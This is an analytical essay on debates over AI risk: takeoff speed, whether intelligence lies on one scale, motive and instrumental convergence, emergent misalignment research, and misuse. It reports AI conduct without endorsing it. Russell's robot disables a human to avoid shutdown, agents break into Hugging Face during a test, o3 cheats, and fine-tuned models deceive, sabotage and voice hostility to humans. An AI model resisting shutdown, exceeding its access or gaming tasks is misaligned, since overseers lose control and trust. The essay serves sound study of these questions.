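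Ord gives a reason to doubt that the loop could run so fast. He calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*. Redesigning the software around a model might take seconds, but designing a better way to train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips could take decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their benefits to run out soon if nothing else changes.

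A minimum generation time would matter more as progress sped up. Suppose each new model brings one doubling but takes at least two months to train. The 27 months in the top row would become 30, but the next ten doublings would take 20 months instead of less than three. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate as AI takes over the research, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much higher rate than before, and finally plateau.

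He also advises caution about estimates of r. Measurements of AI capability are rough, and small differences in r around the threshold lead to very different futures. A return above 1 today is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but the return could fall later as ideas run out. Estimates also depend on the scale used to measure capability. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but exponentially if measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

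### What AI already does in AI research

A weak form of the loop already exists, and Ord lists some minor examples of AI helping to build AI. Researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By 2026, AI was also helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI do more of the work of designing and building its successor.

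These examples are evidence against the view that the loop is a fantasy. They also don't look like an overnight explosion, because AI has been taking on parts of the work for about a decade. AI can do a large share of the work without speeding up research much. If AI did a quarter of the research instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. This calculation is crude, because people freed from some tasks can help with others. But it shows how AI could do more and more of the research for years with modest effects, and then speed it up sharply as the last human tasks disappeared.

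The share of research done by AI is separate from the value of r. If AI took over all the research, research labour would rise enormously and progress would jump for a while, whatever the value of r. After that, the doublings would get shorter only if r was above 1. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, because generation time strongly affects how an explosion would unfold.

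### Which dangers depend on speed

Much of the case for AI risk does not depend on how fast AI improves. A company can build a system with the wrong goals whether development takes a week or thirty years, and Grace's gradual route to losing control does not require an intelligence explosion. Speed matters more to versions of the argument in which a single AI defeats everyone else.

The ten doublings show how a lead could become large without anything happening overnight. If a company's closest rival is three months behind on the same path, the company is ahead by a factor of about 1.4 early in the top row of the table. By the end of that row, three months is worth about three doublings, so the company is ahead by a factor of eight. In the middle row, where progress is steady, the lead stays at 1.4. Even a factor of eight might not be enough to take over the world, and Hanson had listed some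 things that would keep the gap small, such as leaks of information and shared technical standards.

Speed also affects how much people can learn from their mistakes. CeSIA's textbook gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers now fix them in the next version, but in a fast takeoff they might have to find them all before releasing a system that was too powerful to modify safely. Suppose finding and fixing a serious fault takes six months. In the last six months of the top row, capability grows about 25-fold, so the fix would apply to a system long out of date. In the bottom row, it grows by only about 14% in the same time.

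Ord argues that progress doesn't even have to accelerate to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as many advances as a decade did before, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each one. AI could speed up safety research too, so finding and fixing that fault might no longer take six months. But Ord thinks AI would probably speed up the development of new capabilities more.

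## Is superintelligence one quantity that can grow without limit?

Anyone who talks about AI capability doubling assumes that it is a quantity that can double. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent, and they deny that such a ranking exists. Other critics say that intelligence must have a ceiling, or that no amount of it could solve every problem. Careful proponents need to claim only that AI could become much better than people at enough things to take control from them, although some of the pictures and phrases these proponents use suggest a much stronger claim.

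### Lines and staircases

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that people picture the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. He thought the two would be almost the same point on a scale with room for mice and chimpanzees, so a steadily improving AI might seem to leap from one to the other. Bostrom drew a similar scale in *Superintelligence*. Tim Urban turned it into a staircase, with animals on the lower steps, and asked his readers to imagine a machine two steps above humans.

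These drawings make the reasonable point that the cleverest human may be nowhere near the top. They also place every mind on one line, and the empty space above the humans makes it easy to imagine the line going on for ever. Stuart Russell encouraged that idea when he compared the energy in the atom with "unlimited amounts of intelligence", in a remark that Skeptic magazine quotes.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require intelligence to be a single quantity or to grow without limit. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest", which covers many abilities. He also distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence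 is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

### The case against a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued against the idea that intelligence can be placed on a single line. He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody has a measure that would rank them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, though it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

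Kelly also argued from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything should lose to specialists at each thing. Machines as a class have long outdone people at running, lifting and cutting, yet after 200 years of industry no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. He also questioned whether intelligence can grow without limit, since he could think of no other physical quantity that is infinite, and he asked how anyone knows that humans aren't already at the maximum.

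Pinker reached a similar view from psychology. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge of how to pursue some goal in some domain. Finding food, charming a mate and simulating the climate all take different knowledge. He doubted that the concept of general intelligence was coherent.

Both men also argued that thought alone can't solve many of the problems people hope AI will solve. Kelly called the belief that it can "thinkism". He argued that cells take days or years to respond to an experiment, however clever the experimenter, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new. Pinker compared the imagined AI to Laplace's demon, a mythical being that knows where every particle is and can calculate the future. He argued that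 a real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, and only as fast as events happen. This argument doesn't depend on how many dimensions intelligence has.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful version of the case. They accept that some systems are more general than others, meaning they can achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of environments. But they object to turning this into a score, because the result depends on which kinds of task are included and how much each one counts, and for any set of choices, another that is about equally plausible would give a very different result. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with occasional mistakes that hardly any human would make.

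An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions. A critic therefore can't dismiss a system because of one absurd error, and an enthusiast can't infer from a high IQ test score that the system is good at anything else.

### What an average hides

Suppose two systems attempt three tasks and get a score between 0 and 1 on each:

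| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Plain average | Average if task 3 counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A and B have the same plain average. If the third task counts for half, B scores higher, and if it counts for a fifth, A does, with 0.78. If A became perfect at the first two tasks, its plain average would rise to 0.77, but it would still be much worse than B at the third. So a proponent can't conclude from a system's higher overall score that it is better at every task.

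But Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow either. A system that scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 would beat B under any weighting of the tasks, so it would make sense to call it better overall. Kelly argues that trade-offs rule this out for AI and humans. That argument works best when the generalist and the specialist have equal resources, but an AI may have far more hardware than a brain and a large collection of specialised programs. No single machine does everything a person can do, but someone who owns all the machines has all of their abilities. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton's technology policy blog, also describes Kelly's arguments as unconvincing. The same blog published the chess objection to an intelligence explosion.

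The best-known attempt to choose the weights on principle comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or problem that a computer could simulate. Each environment gives rewards that total at most 1, and V is the agent's expected total reward. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula multiplies V by a weight that halves with every extra bit of K, then adds up the results over all computable environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of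 about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores poorly on this measure because it can only play chess. A very simple program that tracks which actions have worked well would score higher.

The result is a single quantity, and it has a maximum. No agent can collect more than 1 in any environment, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so the total can't exceed 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. An agent with a high score could still fail in nearly all of the most complex environments, which presumably include those where the task is to take control of the world, because failing there would lower its score very little.

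Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Measuring program length on a different basic computer can also reverse the ranking of two agents, though Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. So the weights remain open to dispute, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict. The formula doesn't support the staircase either. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans, whose brains are largely specialised for processing sensory information, would score much higher than some existing learning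 algorithms.

### How "better" turned into "omnipotent"

In June 2022 Pinker debated the subject with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist about to spend a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains both sides. Pinker's opening essay defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, so he reasoned that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He added that no physical system can know every law of the world it inhabits. He concluded that there will be "no omnipotent superintelligence", only "better and better gadgets".

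The substitution happens in that last step. Pinker's premises are good reasons to think that no system could solve every problem, but they leave open whether a system could be much better than people at most of the problems people care about, which is roughly what Bostrom meant by "superintelligence". Pinker made the same substitution in his earlier essay, where he described the view he opposed as belief in "a boundless continuum of potency" and in an AI with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence". Kelly did something similar when he assumed that the idea of a superhuman AI depends on an infinite scale.

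Aaronson replied that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, and instead offered an example that didn't involve omnipotence. He imagined an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added thousands of similar copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all working together. He said they would still have limited power over the physical world and wouldn't be able to pursue arbitrary goals perfectly, but he thought they would soon be the leading intellectual force on Earth.

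Pinker answered that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was wrong about quantum physics, and he proposed a world government to prevent war, which Pinker thought impractical however quickly a machine could propose it. Pinker also said that raw speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories to search, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits. Aaronson replied that his imaginary AI had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before he added the speed. His reply seems right, but Ernest Davis, another computer scientist, made a better objection than Pinker's. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910, who rejected both relativity and Darwinian evolution, and getting thousands of mediocre papers. Davis thought a faster Einstein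 would have produced the famous papers quickly, but that nobody could be confident how much more would have followed.

Pinker made a stronger argument about experiments, writing that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. Aaronson had already allowed for this by making his Einstein wait for human physicists to run the tests. The wait matters more for some problems than for others. One commenter argued that the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a quicker thinker could have found it 43 years earlier. A cancer drug trial can't go faster than the disease progresses, while pure mathematics seldom needs experiments.

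The following month, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson passed on a question from the writer Sarah Constantin about *g*, the statistical factor behind people's tendency to do well on other mental tests if they do well on one. Pinker had defended *g* as a measure of human differences, and Constantin asked why it shouldn't also make sense some way beyond the human range. Pinker compared *g* to the overall score in a pentathlon, which ranks athletes but doesn't show how to build a super-athlete. "Superintelligence" seemed to him like "superpower" in the comics, because anybody could recognise Superman, but no single advanced physiology gives a creature flight, X-ray vision and great strength.

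Aaronson pointed out that this was a new position. In June he had understood Pinker to mean that nobody could recognise a superintelligence, and now Pinker was claiming that none could exist. Aaronson proposed a finite standard, a mind as far beyond von Neumann in understanding as von Neumann was beyond an average person. The width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy have limited the size of human brains, and evolution never selected for skill at algebraic number theory. He saw no reason to think that humans were anywhere near the physical limit, which also answers Kelly's question about the maximum. Pinker replied in the comments that something possible may still not be worth building, like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people once predicted.

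In New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), an observer thought the argument was more about definitions than about how minds work. That is a fair description of much of the debate, but whether the kind of mind Aaronson describes could exist, and whether anyone would have reason to build it, are factual questions.

Pinker later discussed the subject by email with the political writer Richard Hanania, who had written about diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania suggested that arguments over *g* had primed people to see intelligence as something real on a linear scale that runs across species and machines. That may explain why people believe in a single scale, but not why they would think it has no upper limit. Diminishing returns are a separate objection, and a good one for some tasks. Even a perfect player of noughts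 and crosses can only draw against a careful child. One reader of the correspondence replied that if aliens with much greater intelligence and better technology were on their way to Earth, nobody would be reassured that they weren't omniscient. This is a good reply to talk of omnipotence, but it assumes the better technology, and diminishing returns cast doubt on how far intelligence alone would provide it.

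Critics and proponents can both wrongly assume that the danger of AI depends on unlimited powers of thought. Aaronson and Pinker didn't share this error, because Aaronson rejected omnipotence. Urban's story of a computer that finds the final theory of physics within an hour makes the error easy to make. A proponent who defended the story against Kelly by insisting that a great enough mind needs no experiments would be making this error.

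### High scores and easy questions

Current measurements give some support to each side. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from a previous best of 169. Six days later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. The index gives a rough ranking of models and shows that the best ones are improving, but like the pentathlon score, it doesn't show that the leader is better than people at every task.

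That same month, in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google researchers presented 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of the 18 models they tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered questions. The researchers traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and found that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

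A proponent therefore can't treat the index as proof of superiority at every task, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of AI as strange still fits the best models. But the Google researchers built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the exam is a poor measure of how often models fail in general. It also isn't evidence that a model is weak at mathematics or programming. Pinker's earlier essay described AI as confined to problems that required no abstract reasoning, which is now badly out of date even if models have trouble with pictures.

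### How large an advantage, and at what

Premise 3 of Grace's outline is only that superhuman systems would together be able to take control, which doesn't require infinite intelligence or superiority at every task. The dispute should be about which abilities taking control would require, and how far ahead of people AI would have to be in each. A huge lead at chess, for example, wouldn't threaten anyone. Bostrom's book lists six abilities that would matter for an AI: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A commenter on Aaronson's blog similarly argued that an AI able to build destructive self-replicating machines wouldn't also need to write novels or understand politics.

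Averages are a poor guide because a plan can fail at its weakest step. Suppose taking control required five steps, and an AI had a 90% chance of managing each one. It would succeed about 59% of the time. If its chance at one step were only 30%, its overall chance would drop to about 20%. A critic who could identify such a step would have a much stronger argument than one who says intelligence has many dimensions. The critic would also have to show that the AI couldn't overcome this weakness by trying again, using a specialised program or paying somebody to help.

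A strange blind spot isn't necessarily a step of that kind. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 even though they were mistaken about how their test was scored.

Pinker wrote that without human cooperation a superintelligent system would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors, its power supply and its robots. Aaronson also accepted that his sped-up geniuses would have limited power over the physical world. Proponents can reply that companies have commercial reasons to connect AI to factories and laboratories, and that an AI could persuade or pay people to do the rest. Someone who thinks physical work will remain a real obstacle can accept a very steep rise in AI's other abilities without expecting humans to lose control. But if people will hand that work over willingly, there is reason to worry even about a system that still fails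 some easy questions.

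## Does the risk depend on an AI that hates or wants to dominate?

Even an AI that could take control from people would need a reason to do it. In films the reason is usually hatred or a lust for power, and critics object that a machine would have neither unless somebody built it in. Proponents commonly answer that the danger is indifference rather than malice, because an AI with an ordinary goal might push aside people who were in the way. This reasoning is sound, but proponents sometimes conclude more from it than it supports. It also doesn't easily account for experiments in which language models began to voice hostility to humans after training on faulty computer code.

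### The argument from evolution

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the critics' case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution, where intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and leave offspring. In their view, intelligence is only an ability to pursue goals, and it doesn't create a drive for domination "any more than horns do". They added that animals got their survival instincts from natural selection, which AI systems never went through, so people can build intelligent AI without those instincts.

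LeCun and Zador supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and that worrying about a robot takeover distracts people from more likely dangers such as AI weapons and lost jobs.

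Proponents can accept much of this. The claim that intelligence supplies the means and not the goal is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is one of their own premises. The article is also a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine will want to rule just because it is clever. Its weak point is assuming that because evolution produced the survival instinct, nothing else will produce anything like it. Selection might even act on AI systems that copy and vary themselves. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites two biologists and an AI researcher who think such "evolvable" AI could be risky long before it reached human-level intelligence. The more common objection, though, is that a machine could have a reason to survive without having a survival instinct.

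### The 2019 debate

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the long argument that followed when LeCun posted the article on Facebook. The first commenter, Elliot Olds, moved the discussion from an AI's emotions to its means of reaching a goal by raising instrumental convergence. He wrote that an AI that had to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it couldn't trade while it was off.

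Stuart Russell illustrated the risk with a toy problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a human will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, and Russell stressed that this required "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun also argued about means. He said he understood the point but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them bad objectives with no safeguards. He made five replies:

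- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Its designers would include safeguards in its objective.
- They could add more terms later if it behaved badly.
- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would beat it.

Zador doubted that killing people would be the best plan, since they might retaliate. A robot powerful enough to ignore that risk could protect its off switch in another way, such as with an impenetrable forcefield.

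After this the two sides began to talk past each other. Russell objected, fairly, that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. But he then insisted that the danger has nothing to do with built-in emotions, although Zador's objection had been about costs. LeCun in turn accused Russell of arguing that "emotions of survival" would inevitably lead to dangerous behaviour, which Russell had explicitly denied. Each described the other's argument as "completely missing the point".

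The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that didn't share human values. Russell answered that companies do it all the time, citing social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell saw this as proof that a powerful company had chosen the wrong objective, and LeCun as proof that companies correct such mistakes. The example supports both of them, but Facebook's software couldn't resist the correction.

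Bengio concluded that the dispute was ultimately about whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell might not. LeCun later proposed a different crux, the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could modify. He also argued that no AI system in 2019 was really autonomous, but that argument is now out of date because of AI agents.

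Russell rejected the claim that a dangerous machine must have a drive to dominate, so the exchange doesn't meet the third condition for a shared error. It would have met that condition if he had replied that any sufficiently clever machine develops a will to live.

### The coffee calculation

Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and that the human will switch it off along the way with probability 0.01. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected value is 0.99. If it disables the human first, it is certain to deliver the coffee but loses some amount c in doing so, which leaves 1 − c. It therefore disables the human whenever c is below 0.01.

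| Situation | Leaves the human alone | Disables the human | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling is free (c = 0) | 0.99 | 1 | Disable |
| c = 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Disable |
| c = 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave alone |
| c = 0.02, but the coffee is worth 10 | 9.9 | 9.98 | Disable |
| Human never interferes, and the robot likes disabling people (c = −0.005) | 1 | 1.005 | Disable |

The calculation proves that a machine can have a reason to harm someone without feeling anything toward them, so LeCun and Zador can't rule out the danger just by showing that machines lack a drive to dominate. The last row shows the special case of hatred, where harming people counts as a benefit and the robot attacks even someone who poses no threat to its task.

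The calculation doesn't show how large c will be in a real machine. Russell's claim "however small" holds only because pressing the button in his example has no cost. If c is positive, the robot will ignore a low enough probability of interference. In a magazine interview that LeCun quoted during the debate, Russell had gone further, saying that if someone threatens the robot on its way to the coffee, "it's going to kill you". That follows only if killing is a smaller loss to the robot than the risk to its coffee.

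Most of LeCun's replies are ways to give the robot a stronger reason not to harm people, such as a safeguard in its objective, or the prospect of a physical attack or a fight with a guardian machine. He is right that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, but that doesn't protect anyone during the errand, and a goal like making money may never be complete. Adding new terms to the objective later works only if the robot allows it, and a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent any change that would make it fetch less.

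Raising c is sensible, but it has two difficulties. First, the penalty has to cover every way of interfering. If the penalty is 0.5 for disabling the human but 0.001 for locking the door to the switch, the robot locks the door. Second, the penalty has to grow with the value of the task. In the fourth row, a penalty that protects the human from a robot with a small task fails when the task is worth ten times as much. LeCun compared leaving out safeguards to building a car without brakes, but brakes, like the guard on Pinker's food processor, deal with a danger that designers already know about.

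### Turner's theorems and Thorstad's objection

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who was trying to prove a version of instrumental convergence in 2019, later reviewed the debate and found it very confused. He thought nobody in it had realised how much the answer depends on the task environment. In his view, they should have asked how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, given a particular environment and their beliefs about the machine's possible objectives. For example, Russell's robot presses the button because his example includes one, while a robot that can only steer around a kitchen might bump into somebody but can't take over anything.

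Turner and colleagues published theorems on this question in 2021. The philosopher David Thorstad explains and criticises the theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The idea is that most objectives favour keeping options open. In a simplified version, an agent can end up in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If ten different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the orders. In the rest, the agent has a reason to stay on.

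Thorstad objects that such a count is little help in predicting how any actual agent will behave. Designers could replace the off state with 91 connected states that the agent can never leave, where it harmlessly counts sheep. By the same count, 91% of objectives would now favour going there. Either this would work, and people have an easy solution, or the agent would regard all 91 states as much the same, and counting states was never a good guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that agents don't get their values at random. Many possible people would rather rob an old lady than help her across the street, but that doesn't mean he was likely to become one of them. Turner himself now warns that it is a misconception to think a reward specifies a trained system's goal.

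Thorstad mainly objects that proponents defend a weaker claim than the one they need. Like Grace, he doubts that agents will seek power just because it would be useful, but his reason is that they usually care about several things. He could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for AI risk needs a still stronger claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit": a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

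Misalignment alone doesn't make an AI dangerous. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in odd ways, as when an agent meant to keep tomatoes watered put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the dry ones. But he knows of no example that comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require. He also asked GPT-4o whether, if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

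That answer is weak evidence about motive, because OpenAI's o3 also told METR that its cheating wasn't what the user wanted, yet it cheated anyway. Thorstad's broader criticism is much stronger, because it requires proponents to explain why a system would care so little about people, or so much about something else, that taking over the world would seem worth it.

The slogan "indifference, not malice" makes this burden easy to miss. Even a completely indifferent machine would leave people alone if it stood to lose more than it gained by fighting them, and a machine that cared about them even a little might leave them alone in many more cases. The slogan also implies that researchers know an AI won't be malicious, which is a prediction about training that the coffee example can't support.

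### Models that voice hostility

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o could turn hostile after they *fine-tuned* it, meaning they gave the finished model further training, on a narrow task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including telling users to electrocute themselves and calling for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

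Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law and other subjects. In one example from *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for quick ways to get money, and a model trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggests robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model by rewarding wrong answers, without giving it any examples to copy.

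In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same subjects.

Those figures count every kind of misaligned answer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured anti-human sentiment separately in eight open models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. The score is the increase in anti-human answers as a share of the largest possible increase, so a model that went from 10% to 55% would score 0.5 (45 points out of a possible 90). Average scores ranged from 0.46 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.07 for Gemma-4-31B and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral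 also became less capable, which may have inflated its score. Qwen's zero may reflect its unusual design, because the fine-tuning method left much of the model untouched.

These results count against LeCun and Zador's expectation that machines will lack hostile tendencies unless people deliberately build them in, since nobody asked these models to dislike humanity. Language models didn't evolve, but they learn from text written by humans, who did, and that text includes plenty of hatred and ambition. The results also count against any proponent who says that AI couldn't be malicious.

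But the experiments measured what the models said, mostly in reply to questions that invited bad answers, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Saying that humans should be wiped out is very different from having a lasting goal and working towards it. Wang and colleagues also found that further training on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries, because an apparently instant recovery in its experiments depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data.

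### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues think the model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens one of them. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made the normal model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other patterns weaken during the harmful training and that restoring them also helps. So the training may weaken the model's usual character as well as strengthen a worse one.

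Vetter and colleagues traced similar patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Training on these pages didn't reliably make models misaligned, even when the researchers turned the pages into questions and answers. But training on questions and answers that a model wrote based on the same pages did, with misalignment rates of up to about 10%. So the form or wording of the training examples seems to matter, as well as their villainous content.

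Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They measured how close each test question was to the training data inside the original model, before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model gave more evil answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment even though the content stayed the same. When they told a model to play an evil character, distance made no such difference. Averaging the questions in groups of up to 20 may have made the correlation look stronger than it is. A persona that comes out more readily in familiar settings could produce a similar pattern, so both accounts may be partly right.

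According to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, a model works out from its training what role it is supposed to play. The post's main evidence is Anthropic's finding that telling a model during training that the bad data is bad can stop the misbehaviour from spreading. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the same research, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and sabotage. Strict warnings against cheating made this more likely, which fits the role explanation because a model that cheats despite a warning has practised disobedience as well as cheating.

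*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers an explanation for why misbehavior spreads beyond the narrow task. Models can learn to misbehave only on that task, but becoming generally bad is a more stable and efficient way to fit the training data. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the spread, which should make both sides less confident about which motives training will produce.

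### What the argument needs in the way of motive

The argument for AI risk doesn't depend on hatred, a survival instinct or a wish to rule. It assumes a system that keeps pursuing some goal across many situations and that, by its own standards, would gain more from taking control than it would lose. If the system also cares about other things, such as people, harm to them counts as part of the loss. Hostility would make a takeover more likely, so evidence of it matters, but finding none wouldn't show that a system was safe. For instance, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored.

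Researchers could distinguish these motives by giving an agent a long task and a way to block a supervisor who might cancel it, then telling the agent that the chance of cancellation was 0%, 10% or 50%. An agent that blocked the supervisor more often as the chance rose would be treating the supervisor as an obstacle, as Russell's robot does. An agent that blocked the supervisor even at 0% would show something closer to hostility. One that never blocked the supervisor, even at 50%, might care about the supervisor's authority, or it might suspect a test.

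They could then make the task more valuable, as in the fourth row of the table. If the models stopped leaving the supervisor alone once the task mattered enough, that would support the proponents' worry that a large enough goal can outweigh a system's concern for people. If more capable models kept leaving the supervisor alone however valuable the task was, even when they had good reason to think nobody was watching, that would be evidence for Thorstad's view.

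## When misuse and misalignment are argued as one risk

An AI with no hostility of its own can still do enormous harm if a hostile person uses it. Debaters often switch between this risk, called misuse, and misalignment without saying so, and then treat a reply about one as a reply about the other.

### Sorting the cases

The grid below asks whether a person intended the harm, and whether the AI pursued a goal its makers did not intend.

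| | The AI pursued a goal its makers intended | The AI pursued a goal they did not intend |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intended the harm** | A terrorist uses an obedient AI to plan an attack | A saboteur steals an AI that its developers cannot control, and releases it |
| **Nobody intended the harm** | A self-driving car kills a pedestrian because its engineers had turned off the emergency brake | Agents in a hacking test break into another company to learn how the test is scored |

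The saboteur's case is both misuse and misalignment. Either better security or a better-trained system would have prevented it, so there is little point in arguing over which it is. The agents are the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a crash in early 2018 in which an Uber car killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

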